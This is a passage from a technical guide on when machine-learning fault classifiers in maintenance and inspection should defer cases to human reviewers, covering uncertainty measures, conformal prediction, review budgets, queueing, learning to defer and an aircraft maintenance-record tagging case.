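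Computing time depends on the method. *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* (Sapoutzoglou, Ribaira and colleagues, 2026) compared an ensemble of five networks with a Bayesian network on photographs of electric shaver casings with printing defects. The ensemble took 0.063 seconds per image, and the Bayesian network took 0.507 seconds because of its repeated runs. Either is fast enough for an analyst's queue, though the ensemble also requires training and storing five models.

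With two defect types, the Bayesian network had an epistemic uncertainty of zero in every experiment, while the ensemble still showed some disagreement. Sapoutzoglou and colleagues attribute the zero to the method and the small test set, and don't take it as proof that the model had nothing left to learn. With three types, the Bayesian network classified at best 83% of images correctly and the ensemble 75%, a difference of two images in a test set of 24. The researchers intend the system to pass doubtful items to a person, but have not yet tested that step.

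Reviewing only the cases where models disagree misses errors that all the models share. Models trained on the same records learn the same wrong labels and see no examples of the fault types missing from those records, so they may agree on a wrong answer.

### Distance from the training data

A more direct test for unfamiliarity is the distance from a case to the nearest training case. The engineer describes each case by a set of numbers, such as vibration strength at several frequencies, and scales them so that no single one dominates. The distance between two cases is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their scaled numbers. A case far from every training case goes to a person, whatever its top probability. The same idea works for text. In the aircraft example discussed later, the labels of similar past records are used to support a proposed label.

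The system has to keep the training cases and search them for each new case. This is quick for archives of moderate size. In the power-network study, a nearest-neighbour classifier took 1.3 milliseconds per snapshot, about as long as LightGBM.

To detect unfamiliar cases, the system has to use the distance to the nearest training case. Phung and colleagues also tested a margin based on distances, which is the distance to the nearest training snapshot of the second-closest fault type minus the distance to the nearest one of the closest type. It needs no trained classifier and found errors almost as well as the top probability, with 69%, 100% and 56% of them in the least certain tenth. But it measures ambiguity between fault types, so it can miss unfamiliar cases. A snapshot at distances of 2 and 3 from the two nearest types has a margin of 1, while one far from all the training data, at distances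 of 50 and 60, has a margin of 10 and would count as more certain.

Distance from the training data has the opposite weakness, because it can miss ambiguous cases. High-resistance faults of different types lie close together and close to normal operation, so an ambiguous case may have many near neighbours and still get the wrong label. Distance can also flag a healthy pump for review if the pump starts running at a new speed, since every reading may then be far from the training data.

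Sapoutzoglou's inspection system includes a related check, an anomaly detector trained only on photographs of good casings. It flags anything that differs from them, so it can flag a type of defect that nobody has recorded yet. The check takes 0.25 seconds per image. The next step is a classifier, which can still only choose from the known defect types.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives each case a set of possible labels instead of a single label, and guarantees how often, on average, the set contains the right one. *Uncertainty-aware Feedback Loop Diagnosis* (Dekhovich, Smith and Soloviev, 2026) describes the standard procedure, which needs a calibration set of labelled cases not used in training.

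1. Choose a score for how badly a label fits a case. A common choice is one minus the probability that the classifier gives to that label.
2. Calculate this score for the true label of each of the n calibration cases.
3. Choose α, the share of sets that may miss the true label. Multiply n + 1 by 1 − α, round up to a whole number k, and use the k-th smallest score as the threshold.
4. For a new case, put every label whose score is no higher than the threshold into the set.

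Suppose the calibration set has nine bearings, with scores of 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.55 and 0.80. With α = 0.2, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth-smallest score is 0.55. The set for a new bearing therefore contains every label with a probability of at least 0.45.

| New bearing | Healthy | Lubrication problem | Ring fault | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | healthy |
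| B | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.47 | lubrication problem, ring fault |
| C | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | empty |

A simple rule is to accept a label when it is the only one in the set. The system would then accept A, send B to a reviewer with a shortlist of two labels, and send C to a reviewer without a shortlist.

The set for a new case is guaranteed to contain the true label with a probability of at least 1 − α, here 80%. Statisticians call this probability coverage, but "inclusion rate" avoids confusion with the share of cases a classifier decides without review. The guarantee holds even if the classifier is poor or badly calibrated, though the sets are then less informative. It requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the cases is equally probable. Independent draws from the same source meet this condition.

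The guarantee is an average over all cases, so it does not mean that bearing A has an 80% chance of being healthy. Accuracy can also be below 80% among the cases with a single label. For example, suppose that out of 1,000 bearings, 400 get a set of two labels that always includes the right one and 600 get a single label. An inclusion rate of 80% requires 800 correct sets, so only 400 of the 600 single labels need to be right. The system would then accept those 600 without review at an accuracy of 67%.

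The same average can hide errors on rare faults. If 10 of 1,000 bearings are faulty, the sets could omit the fault for all 10 and still have an inclusion rate of 99%. One solution is to set a separate threshold for each true class, as Dekhovich and colleagues do for each type of defect. Guaranteeing an inclusion rate of 95% for a class then requires at least 19 labelled examples of it. With fewer, k is larger than n, and the guarantee holds only if every set includes that class.

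In their application, a scanner examines a silicon wafer patch by patch and stops when the system has exactly one answer, present or absent, for every type of defect. The system scanned an average of 61% of each wafer and labelled 97.9% of wafers correctly, compared with 98.8% for a network that used the complete image. Some wafers never met the stopping rule, and overall accuracy rose to 98.4% when the system passed their complete scans to that network.

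When the researchers raised α from 0.05 to 0.10, which allows more misses, the scanned share rose from 56% to 70%. This is because a higher α can leave sets empty. In the bearing example, α = 0.4 lowers the threshold to 0.15, so a label needs a probability of at least 0.85. The set for bearing B is then empty, and so is the set for a bearing with an 80% probability of being healthy, which the system would previously have accepted. Anyone who uses single-label sets to decide on reviews should therefore measure the review rate at several values of α.

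Dekhovich and colleagues warn that their final system has no exact guarantee, because they adjust the thresholds after calibration and this changes when the scanner stops. A maintenance team could also lose the guarantee by calibrating only on cases that reviewers have already checked, because those are mostly doubtful cases and are not exchangeable with the rest.

Conformal prediction takes almost no computation. It works with any score the engineer chooses. With the score above, it detects ambiguous cases but misses confident errors, as the top probability does. For example, a bearing with a ring fault and a 97% predicted probability of being healthy gets a set containing only "healthy". The guarantee allows for a certain share of such misses but doesn't identify them.

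### Errors in the sensor reading

The measures so far treat the sensor reading as exact. If a small change in the reading would change the label, the label is doubtful even when the top probability is fairly high. Engineers can test for this by propagating the sensor's known error through the model, which means calculating how much that error could change each output probability. One way is to run the model perhaps 1,000 times, adding a new random error of the right size to the reading each time, and record the range of each probability.

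Each class then has a band instead of a single value. If "ring fault" has a probability of 0.62 ± 0.15 and "healthy" has 0.38 ± 0.15, the bands run from 0.47 to 0.77 and from 0.23 to 0.53. They overlap, so the system withholds the label. With an error of ± 0.05 they would not overlap, and the system would accept "ring fault".

Mari, Bucci and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Measurement Uncertainty on Fault Diagnosis Systems*, tried this on four new 1.5-kilowatt electric motors. They left one intact, short-circuited two turns of the winding in the second, cut the ring that connects the rotor bars in the third, and drilled a hole into a rotor bar in the fourth. A neural network classified the motors' condition from vibration readings, with separate results for two measurement directions, x and y.

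| | x-axis | y-axis |
|---|---|---|
| Classifications | 19,992 | 19,992 |
| Wrong before the check | 214 (1.1%) | 897 (4.5%) |
| Withheld because the bands overlapped | 265 (1.3%) | 1,440 (7.2%) |
| Wrong among those withheld | 90 | 602 |
| Wrong but accepted | 124 | 295 |

The check caught 42% of the errors on the x-axis and 67% on the y-axis, while withholding only 1% and 4% of the correct labels. On the y-axis, the share of wrong labels among those accepted fell from 4.5% to 1.6%. Mari and colleagues call for repeating the analysis when a label is withheld, which is sensible when the doubt comes from measurement error and may avoid a human review.

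The other 58% and 33% of the errors passed the check, meaning they were larger than the sensor's error could explain. The data for each condition came from a single motor, so the network may have learned to recognise the individual motors as well as their faults. Its accuracy could be lower on other motors of the same model.

Repeated runs multiply the computing time, although simpler formulas can approximate the bands in a single pass. The sensor error is also easy to get wrong. The standard for the voltage sensors in the power-network study limits total error to 1%. Phung and colleagues found that researchers often treat this limit as the standard deviation, or typical error, which simulates a device that exceeds the limit in 56% of its readings. Phung and colleagues instead assume that 99% of readings meet the limit, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.33%. Using 1% as the standard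 deviation would make the bands about three times too wide and send many sound labels to review.

### Confident errors

Score-based routing sends a person only the cases with low confidence scores, so it misses errors with high scores. These errors can arise when a new type of fault appears, a sensor fails or a machine starts to operate differently.

A classifier can give a faulty part a very low fault probability when a reading falls outside the range of its training data. Suppose a classifier calculates a bearing's fault probability from its vibration level v, as 1 / (1 + e^(8 − 2v)). Healthy bearings have a level of about 1 and faulty ones about 7, which gives fault probabilities of about 0.25% and 99.75%. If the sensor comes loose from a faulty bearing and its reading drops to 0, the formula gives a fault probability of 0.03%, lower than for a healthy bearing, because the classifier learned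 only that less vibration means less risk. If people review only bearings with a fault probability above 1%, nobody checks this one and it keeps running.

New fault types cause a similar problem because softmax probabilities add up to one across the known classes. If an unknown fault looks a little like an inner ring fault and nothing like the other classes, the classifier can assign nearly all the probability to "inner ring fault".

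The most relevant test of new fault types is by Lian and colleagues, who compared five ways of detecting faults absent from training, across several bearing datasets. In one dataset, the known classes were normal, inner ring fault and outer ring fault, and the unknown ones were rolling-element faults and four combinations of faults. They scored each method by the probability that it gives a randomly chosen unknown case a higher doubt score than a randomly chosen known one.

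The diagnostic network's own top probability came last, with an average rank of 4.28 out of 5. The top probability of the separate sample selector ranked 3.56. The best method, at 1.22, combined the selector's top probability with a form of entropy that reflects how unfamiliar a case is. The researchers had trained this method with examples of anomalies from other datasets. The ability to detect unknown faults improved during training and later declined, which the researchers attribute to a conflict between the aims of diagnosis and anomaly detection. A team that tunes a classifier only for accuracy on known faults might therefore make it worse at recognising new ones.

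The score most readily available for routing was the weakest of the five at this task. These results are rankings, so they don't show how many unknown faults would score above 90% and go unreviewed.

The evidence on failed sensors and new operating conditions is less direct. When Phung and colleagues removed one of the three sensors, average accuracy fell from 92.0% to 86.3% on the 13-node feeder, from 96.5% to 93.5% on the 34-node feeder and from 90.0% to 81.7% on the 123-node feeder. Removing two sensors lowered the average to between 68% and 80%, and accuracy on the 123-node feeder fell to 55% without the most important pair. Changing the operating conditions, by training at low electrical load and testing at high load, reduced accuracy by only 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points.

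The researchers recommend flagging low-confidence results when two sensors are missing, but they did not repeat the deferral test with sensors missing. If the top probability falls along with accuracy, routing would still catch many of the extra errors. If it stays high, deferring 4–16% of cases would no longer deliver 99% accuracy, and an operator could not detect the problem from the scores. An operator can check this before deployment by removing two sensors' readings from old data and counting the wrong labels that still score above the threshold.

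Checks that don't use the classifier's score can catch some of these errors. A rule can flag a vibration reading of zero from a running machine, and a distance check can flag readings unlike any in the training data. A fault with readings close to a healthy machine's would pass both checks, leaving routine inspections and random checks of accepted cases as the only ways to find it before a breakdown.

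## Setting thresholds for a limited review team

Suppose a classifier handles 1,000 cases a day and its reviewers have time for 150. If they had unlimited time, the costs of errors and reviews would determine the threshold. A limited team may have to stop before reaching that threshold, so its manager needs to know how much accuracy each extra review adds. The manager can estimate this by using old cases to plot accuracy against the number of reviews.

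### The accuracy-workload curve

The curve plots joint accuracy against the review rate. To draw it, the engineers need a validation set, meaning cases with known true labels that they did not use for training.

1. Run the classifier on the validation set. For each case, record a measure of doubt and whether the label is right.
2. Sort the cases from most to least doubtful.
3. For each number k, suppose that a person reviews the k most doubtful cases. Count the wrong labels among the other cases and add the errors the reviewer would make on the k.
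4. Divide the total by the number of cases, subtract the result from one to get joint accuracy, and plot it against the review rate.

If the team can review 15% of cases, the engineer finds the 15% point on the curve and sets the threshold at the doubt score of the last case within that 15%. If the plant instead needs a certain accuracy, the engineer finds the lowest review rate that reaches it, and the manager can use that rate to work out how many reviewers to hire.

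The validation set should contain the same mix of cases as the daily work. Engineers often add faults to get enough examples, and the curve then needs weights to correct for this. If faults make up 10% of the validation set but 1% of the plant's cases, each fault should count as 0.1 of a case and each healthy item as 1.1.

### An example with 1,000 cases a day

Suppose that the 1,000 daily cases fall into four groups:

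| Cases | Chance that each label is wrong | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 20 |
| 100 | 20% | 20 |
| 250 | 5% | 12.5 |
| 600 | 1% | 6 |

Without review, the classifier averages 58.5 errors a day and is 94.15% accurate. The next table shows what happens when people review the most doubtful groups first.

| Reviews a day | Errors left, perfect reviewer | Joint accuracy | Errors left, reviewer wrong on 10% of cases | Joint accuracy |
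|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.5 | 94.15% | 58.5 | 94.15% |
| 50 | 38.5 | 96.15% | 43.5 | 95.65% |
| 150 | 18.5 | 98.15% | 33.5 | 96.65% |
| 400 | 6 | 99.40% | 46 | 95.40% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 100% | 100 | 90.00% |

A perfect reviewer removes 20 errors in the first 50 reviews, 20 in the next 100, 12.5 in the next 250 and only 6 in the last 600. The average number of reviews needed to find one error rises from 2.5 in the first group to 100 in the last.

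A reviewer who is wrong on 10% of cases leaves the fewest errors by reviewing 150 cases a day. Reviewing the next 250 as well would replace 12.5 classifier errors with 25 reviewer errors. Reviewing every case would leave 100 errors, far more than the classifier makes alone.

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) prove in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* the general rule that review raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the classifier on the cases sent for review. They tested the rule on a classifier that predicts when the Columbia River is warmer than 18°C, a level that can harm salmon. Under this rule, review should start to help at a reviewer accuracy of about 93%, and the measured point was between 90% and 95%.

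It is safer to compare the reviewer with the classifier separately in each group, because applying the rule to a whole batch can be misleading. The classifier is wrong on 13% of the 400 most doubtful cases, so a reviewer who is wrong on 10% meets the rule, and review does reduce errors from 58.5 to 46. But 250 of those reviews together introduce more errors than they correct.

The flat end of the curve is also hard to measure. If a validation set has six errors among its 600 most certain cases, the true average number of errors in 600 such cases could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 13. An engineer who wants to promise 99% accuracy at a review rate of 40% would need a larger validation set.

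### Where the curve flattens

Andersen and Maalej (2022), in *Efficient, Uncertainty-based Moderation of Neural Networks Text Classifiers*, measured how classifier scores changed with the share of cases reviewed, using Wikipedia comments, film reviews and newsgroup posts. Their best classifier of abusive comments had a micro F1 score (equal to accuracy when every case has exactly one label) of 94.1%. The score rose to 99.37% when a simulated moderator corrected any errors in the 23.9% of comments the classifier was least certain about. This removed 89% of the errors. Random review would have needed almost four times as many checks to reach the same score.

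The simulated moderator always gave the right answer. A moderator who was wrong on 3% of the reviewed comments would add errors to 0.7% of all comments, which would more than double the errors remaining in 0.63% of comments.

Andersen and Maalej suggest stopping where the curve is furthest above the straight line for random review. In the 1,000-case example, this is at 150 reviews, where selective review has removed 40 errors and random review would have removed about 9. The next group of cases has an error rate of 5%, lower than the overall rate of 5.85%.

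This rule is a convenient way to find the bend in the curve, but it ignores how much harm errors do. If every error probability were ten times lower, the rule would still recommend 150 reviews, although the last 100 would find only two errors. And if preventing one error is worth the effort of 100 reviews, a perfect reviewer should continue well past 150, because a 5% chance of preventing an error is worth the effort of five reviews.

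### Two thresholds and a fixed budget

The January 2026 framework of Muric and Minton starts from the number of reviews a team can complete. Like the cost rule, it sets a lower and an upper threshold on the probability p that a case is positive, and a person reviews the cases in between. It searches for the pair that gives the best result without exceeding that number of reviews.

If the goal is accuracy, the value of reviewing a case is the chance that its automatic label is wrong, which is min(p, 1 − p). A perfect reviewer prevents an average of 0.1 errors per case at p = 0.9 and 0.5 at p = 0.5. The team therefore starts with the cases nearest 0.5 and works outwards until it reaches its review capacity.

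If the goal is a high F1 score, the reviews should centre on a lower probability. Muric and Minton cite a result that the best cut-off for F1 is half the highest F1 the classifier can reach. For a classifier that can reach 0.6, the cut-off is 0.3.

Muric and Minton explored the trade-off with Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation with random draws and averages the results. They gave each of 10,000 cases a probability from one of two clusters, one near 0 and the other near 1. The clusters were equal in size or split 70 to 30 in either direction. They tested all 900 pairs of 30 lower and 30 upper thresholds, running each pair 100 times.

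Additional review brought diminishing returns in every mix. With equal clusters and a budget of 20%, the best F1 was about 0.93. The probabilities in the lower cluster average 2/17, so without review about 12% of the simulated labels would be wrong and F1 would be about 0.88. Reviewing a fifth of the cases therefore removed roughly 40% of the errors, while Andersen and Maalej removed 89% with slightly more review. The gain from a review budget depends on how concentrated the errors are among the doubtful cases, so each plant has to measure how F1 changes with the amount of review on its own data.

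Reaching the same F1 in the simulation took much more review when most probabilities were near 0, as they are in most maintenance work. F1 ignores correctly labelled negatives, so the same number of errors lowers it more when positives are rare. This is a more likely explanation than the one Muric and Minton give, which is that the predictions are less confident. The simulation's two clusters are mirror images, so the predictions are equally confident in every mix, and accuracy at a given review rate would be the same.

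#### Testing the framework

Muric and Minton assume calibrated scores and perfect reviewers, and acknowledge both as limitations. The result can change considerably if either assumption is wrong. In the 1,000-case example, a perfect reviewer improves accuracy with every extra review, so a manager with capacity for 400 reviews would use all of it. If the reviewer is wrong on 10% of cases, 400 reviews leave 46 errors, more than the 33.5 left after 150. Calibration matters most for the cases nobody checks. If the 600 unreviewed labels have an error rate of 3% instead of the supposed 1%, 18 errors remain after 400 perfect reviews, not 6.

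Their test on real data does not check calibration. They applied the method to a system that decides whether two records describe the same thing, and calculated an F1 above 0.985 with less than 3% of record pairs reviewed. They had no true labels for these pairs, so they simulated labels from the system's own probabilities. An overconfident system would therefore have scored just as well. They present the result only as a demonstration that the procedure runs.

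Another problem is that the upper threshold has no effect on the stated objective. Equation 1 adds up p for every case above the upper threshold and every case between the two thresholds, which is the same as adding up p for every case above the lower threshold. Muric and Minton found in their simulation that the upper threshold made little difference and attributed this to the shape of the score distribution, but their equation already implies that its expected effect is zero.

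The objective counts only true positives, so a system could maximise it by labelling everything positive without any review. For the 1,000 bearings described earlier, this would find all ten faults and raise 990 false alarms. A footnote in the paper gives the total number of correct decisions as an alternative objective, and either that or a total cost would be a better choice for anyone using the framework. The F1 results do not have this flaw, because F1 penalises false positives.

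#### A budget with unequal costs

Yu and colleagues prove that when errors have different costs, a team with time for k reviews should choose the k cases with the largest expected savings, leaving out any case where the expected saving is negative. At the bearing costs used earlier, a bearing with a 9% fault probability comes before one with a 50% probability, even though the label on the second looks more doubtful. One more review would be worth the expected saving on the first case the team has no time for.

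Judging a review rule only by how many errors it catches can make a poor rule look good. In the river study, a missed warm day counted as much as 100 reviews and a false alarm as much as three. A hand-made rule caught 93% of the classifier's errors by reviewing 75% of days, but its average daily loss from errors and reviews combined was equivalent to 1.24 reviews. Having a perfect reviewer check every day would have reduced the loss to 1. Chow's confidence rule reviewed 31% of days and had a loss of 0.42.

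### Comparing ways to choose cases

An engineer may want to know whether one measure of doubt picks better cases than another before anyone has estimated the costs. Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015), in *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*, propose three measures:

- Nonrejected accuracy is the share of right labels among the cases that the classifier decides alone.
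- Classification quality is the share of all cases that the system routes correctly, either by accepting a right label or by sending a wrong one to review.
- Rejection quality is the ratio of wrong to right labels among reviewed cases, divided by the same ratio among all cases. Random review gives a value of about 1.

The 1,000-case example gives these values:

| Reviews | Nonrejected accuracy | Classification quality | Rejection quality |
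|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95.95% | 93.15% | 10.7 |
| 150 | 97.82% | 87.15% | 5.9 |
| 400 | 99.00% | 64.65% | 2.4 |

Nonrejected accuracy rises with more review, while the other two measures fall. Classification quality is highest here without any review, at 94.15%, because it counts an unnecessary review as heavily as an undetected error. Reviewing a case therefore improves classification quality only if the label is more likely wrong than right. That condition is far too strict for maintenance, where a missed fault can cost as much as 100 reviews.

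The three measures therefore cannot set the review rate, but they can compare two rankings at the same rate. Condessa and colleagues also identify comparisons that need no cost estimates, as long as a review costs no more than an error. If two systems review the same number of cases, the one that accepts fewer wrong labels is better, and if they accept the same number of wrong labels, the one that needs fewer reviews is better.

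### A fixed threshold or a daily quota

A fixed threshold sends every case above a set level of doubt to review, however many there are. A fixed quota sends the same number every day, starting with the most doubtful cases. On an average day in the example, a threshold at a 10% chance of error and a quota of 150 select the same cases.

On other days the quota and the threshold give different results. Suppose that a cold spell doubles the two doubtful groups to 100 and 200 cases, and that the other cases are 250 with a 5% error rate and 450 with a 1% error rate. The classifier now makes 97 errors. A perfect reviewer with a quota of 150 would remove 50 errors and leave 47. Reviewing all 300 cases selected by the threshold would leave only 17 errors, but would take the team two days.

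On a quiet day with half the usual number of doubtful cases, the threshold sends 75 to review. The quota adds another 75 from the group with a 5% error rate. A reviewer who is wrong on 10% of cases would raise the expected number of errors among those added cases from 3.75 to 7.5.

A team can sensibly combine a threshold with a quota by sending only cases above the threshold to review and starting with the most valuable ones until it reaches the quota. It then needs a rule for the cases left over. Accepting the classifier's label is reasonable for an archive record, but for a critical pump it may be better to send a technician without waiting for the review.

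A quota is easiest to apply to a batch, such as a month of old work orders, because the system can rank all the cases before the team starts. Alarms arrive throughout the day, so nobody can tell at nine in the morning whether a case will be among the day's 150 most doubtful. For alarms, the system needs a provisional threshold based on recent days, which it raises if the day's review places fill too quickly.

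### Waiting times near full capacity

A team that can just keep up on average will still have long queues, because cases arrive unevenly and some reviews take longer than others. The simplest queueing model assumes one reviewer, arrivals at random moments and review times that follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. If u is the share of the reviewer's capacity in use, the average wait before a review starts is:

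average review time × u / (1 − u)

Suppose that a review takes three minutes on average, so one person can do 160 in an eight-hour day.

| Reviews a day | Capacity in use | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 3 minutes |
| 120 | 75% | 9 minutes |
| 144 | 90% | 27 minutes |
| 150 | 94% | 45 minutes |
| 155 | 97% | 93 minutes |

Going from 150 to 155 reviews a day adds 3% to the work but doubles the wait. At 170 a day, the backlog grows by ten cases every day. These figures are long-run averages, so a single busy day can be much worse. The waits would be half as long if every review took exactly three minutes, and longer if one fault set off a burst of alarms.

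Reviewing the most doubtful cases first shortens their wait without adding staff. With 150 reviews a day, moving the 50 most doubtful cases to the front of the queue would cut their average wait from 45 minutes to about 4, but raise the average for the other 100 to about 65.

Waiting also changes the threshold, because the cost of a review includes the cost of delay. Models of deferral usually assume a fixed cost and an immediate answer, as Lykouris and Weng (2024) point out in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*. Their model adds a queue and a review capacity that varies over time. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) makes the cost of deferral depend on how busy the experts are. In the bearing example, a review cost 50, of which 10 was for delay. If a long queue raised the cost of delay to 60, a review would cost 100, and the lower threshold for a perfect reviewer would rise from a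 fault probability of 1% to 2%.

Past demand can be a poor guide when a manager plans a larger team. *Diagnosis and Recovery in AI Workflows with Scarce Expert Capacity* (Zhou, Zhang and Peng, 2026) simulated automated software work in which a system could ask an expert to diagnose a failure or first attempt a repair itself. When the expert team was larger, the system made more requests before its first repair attempt. The study did not cover maintenance, but a larger team might also receive more requests in a plant where technicians have stopped asking a busy analyst for a second opinion.

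### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold depends only on how likely the classifier is to be wrong, while learning to defer also estimates how likely the reviewer is to be right on the same case. The basic rule in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) is to defer when the reviewer is at least as likely to be right as the classifier.

Suppose the classifier is 70% sure of an electrical fault, and analysts working from vibration data are right about such faults only 60% of the time. The system should then keep its own label. If the classifier is 90% sure of a lubrication problem and analysts are right about those 98% of the time, a review would help. A confidence threshold of 80% would wrongly send the electrical fault to analysts and let the lubrication problem skip review.

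A common way to train such a system is to add "defer" to the classifier's list of classes. Each training case needs a true label and the reviewer's answer. Training always raises the score of the true class, but raises the score of "defer" only when the reviewer was right. In use, the system defers if "defer" has the highest score. Over many training cases, the "defer" score tends to become higher for the kinds of case the reviewer judges well.

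Engineers can also leave an existing classifier unchanged and train only the routing. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. Its method lets engineers change the share of deferred cases without retraining, which is useful when an analyst is on leave. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason to train the classifier and the routing separately. Joint training can leave the classifier poorly trained on the cases likely to be deferred, so it performs badly on them if no reviewer is available.

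#### Several reviewers with limited time

With several reviewers, the system adds each one's fee to the expected cost of their errors and compares the totals. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil et al., 2026) extends the comparison to the information the reviewer receives. Suppose the expected cost of errors on one case is 300 for the classifier alone, 120 for a general analyst who charges 50, and 40 for a specialist who charges 150. The totals are 300, 170 and 190, so the analyst should get the case. If a second vibration measurement costs 30 and halves the analyst's expected cost of errors to 60, the analyst's total falls to 140, so the system should order the measurement too.

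Alves and colleagues assign a whole batch of cases at once, such as a day's cases, with a limit for each person. If the system chose the best reviewer for each case separately, the best analyst could receive all of them. The table shows why assigning cases together can help, using the expected cost of errors for two analysts who each have time for one case.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst A | 10 | 20 |
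| Analyst B | 15 | 60 |

Analyst A is better at both cases. If the system assigns the cases one at a time, in order, A gets the first and B gets the second, for a total of 70. If it assigns both together, A gets the second and B gets the first, for a total of 35.

The method uses a classifier to estimate the true label, a second model to estimate each expert's chance of being right, and an optimiser to find the assignments with the lowest estimated cost of errors within the team's workload limits. The system applies these limits only when it assigns cases, so a new rota does not require retraining. In tests on fraud alerts with teams of nine simulated analysts, the method reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. A formula generated the analysts' mistakes, so the result does not show how well the method would predict the mistakes of real people.

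#### Reviewers whose accuracy changes

A reviewer's accuracy can change during a shift, for example because of fatigue. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) tracks how much work a person has done and keeps the total between a lower and an upper limit. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) updates its estimates of each person's ability during use, whereas most earlier methods learn them once from old data.

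Mou and colleagues give the routing model a record of the reviewer's recent right and wrong answers. They tested it on small photographs of animals and vehicles, using simulated reviewers whose accuracy over a session followed that of three real people. Average accuracy rose by 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points compared with a system that ignored time. The gains were similar when they replayed the people's actual answers, but 200 answers per person were too few to confirm the smallest gain.

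Most of the gain came from accounting for how accuracy usually changes over a session. Removing the record of recent answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points. A maintenance team could therefore try a much simpler version, such as sending fewer borderline cases at times of day when its own records show more mistakes. Mou and colleagues warn that such records could be used to monitor individual workers, and recommend using them only to route cases.

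#### The data a maintenance shop may lack

To learn where a reviewer is more accurate than the classifier, a system needs the classifier's label, the reviewer's own answer and the true state for the same case. Many work-order systems store only the final label, so the reviewer's answer overwrites the classifier's. The true state is often unknown unless someone opens the machine.

Reviewers also see only the cases that the system sends them, a problem that Lykouris and Weng call selective sampling. If reviewers have never checked a confident "healthy" label, the team can't tell from their records whether they would have found faults that the classifier missed. The team therefore has to send them some confident cases as well.

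Some methods for several reviewers also require every person to answer every training case. Alves and colleagues need only one answer per case, which is closer to normal practice, but estimating each analyst's accuracy still takes many reviews. If an analyst is right on 90 of 100 cases of one fault type, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 95%. Collecting 100 cases for each of three analysts and five fault types would require 1,500 reviews with confirmed outcomes, which could take many years for rare faults.

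With little data, a learned rule can do worse than a simple one. Yu and colleagues trained two simplified versions of learning to defer on 707 days of river data, using simulated reviewers who were right 90% of the time. These versions cost 1.05 and 1.31 reviews a day, compared with 0.42 for Chow's confidence rule. They tested only one task and did not retrain the classifier, so full versions might do better. Most maintenance teams should still start with a threshold from the accuracy-workload curve. They should also store the classifier's label, the reviewer's answer and the repair finding separately. After a few hundred confirmed cases, a simple table of the classifier's and reviewers' error rates for common fault types would show where review helps.

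## A worked case: tagging aircraft maintenance records

Iyer, Virani and colleagues (2022) at GE Research tested selective review on aircraft records in *Mixed Initiative Approach for Reliable Tagging of Maintenance Records with Machine Learning*. Their classifier tagged some records alone and set the rest aside for people. They used a language model that is small and old by current standards, so their accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest, but the routing rule and the comparison with manual tagging also apply to newer classifiers.

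### The records and the classifier

Technicians describe a problem and its repair in free text, and staff file the record under a code for the aircraft system. The codes follow a numbering scheme from the Air Transport Association (ATA). Chapter 32, for example, is landing gear, and chapter 73 is engine fuel and control.

The archive held 142,936 records. After the researchers dropped tags that occurred only once, 142,813 records and 454 tags remained. Eight of those tags covered about 40% of the archive, or roughly 55,000 records, and the researchers kept only these eight to make the task easier. They trained the classifier on 80% of these records and tested it on the rest.

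The classifier used BERT-tiny, a small version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT-tiny turns each text into a set of numbers, and extra layers turn those numbers into one of the eight tags. In one version, the researchers trained only the extra layers on the maintenance records. In another, they also fine-tuned BERT-tiny, adjusting all its parameters on the same records.

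Iyer and colleagues expect that using all 454 tags would make the classifier less accurate and leave more records for people. A classifier with eight tags also cannot correctly tag the other 60% of the archive, and nobody knows which records those are until someone tags them. The experiment was therefore considerably easier than normal tagging.

### Routing by the nearest training records

The routing rule comes from earlier work by the same group. Virani, Iyer and Yang (2019), in *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning*, proposed relying on a prediction only if similar training cases support it. For the aircraft records, the rule works as follows:

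1. The classifier predicts a tag for the new record.
2. The system finds the k training records most similar to it, once using BERT-tiny's numbers and once using the output of the next layer.
3. It lists every tag that occurs among these neighbours.
4. If the predicted tag is the only one on the list, the prediction gets the status "I know" and the system accepts it.
5. If the list contains the predicted tag and others, the status is "I may know". If the predicted tag is missing, it is "I don't know". In both cases the record goes to a person.

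With k = 3, the system looks up three neighbours in each of two places and defers the record if any neighbour has a different tag. A reviewer could then see the neighbours' tags as a shortlist, along with the old records. The researchers expect this to make reviewers faster and more accurate, but they did not test it.

Raising k from 3 to 10 makes the rule stricter. The ten nearest records include the three nearest, so every record that passes with k = 10 also passes with k = 3, but some pass only with k = 3. Coverage therefore falls, and accuracy rises if the newly deferred records have a higher error rate than those that still pass. Iyer and colleagues found both effects.

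An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 records are clear. The classifier is right on 99% of them, and each neighbour has a 99% chance of sharing the predicted tag. The other 200 are doubtful, with 60% of predictions right and a 70% chance that each neighbour agrees. If the neighbours' tags are independent, the system accepts these numbers:

| | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
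| Clear records accepted | 753 | 654 |
| Doubtful records accepted | 24 | 0 |
| Coverage | 78% | 65% |
| Accuracy of accepted tags | 97.8% | 99.0% |

The stricter rule removes the 24 doubtful records but also defers 99 clear ones, nearly all of which had the right tag.

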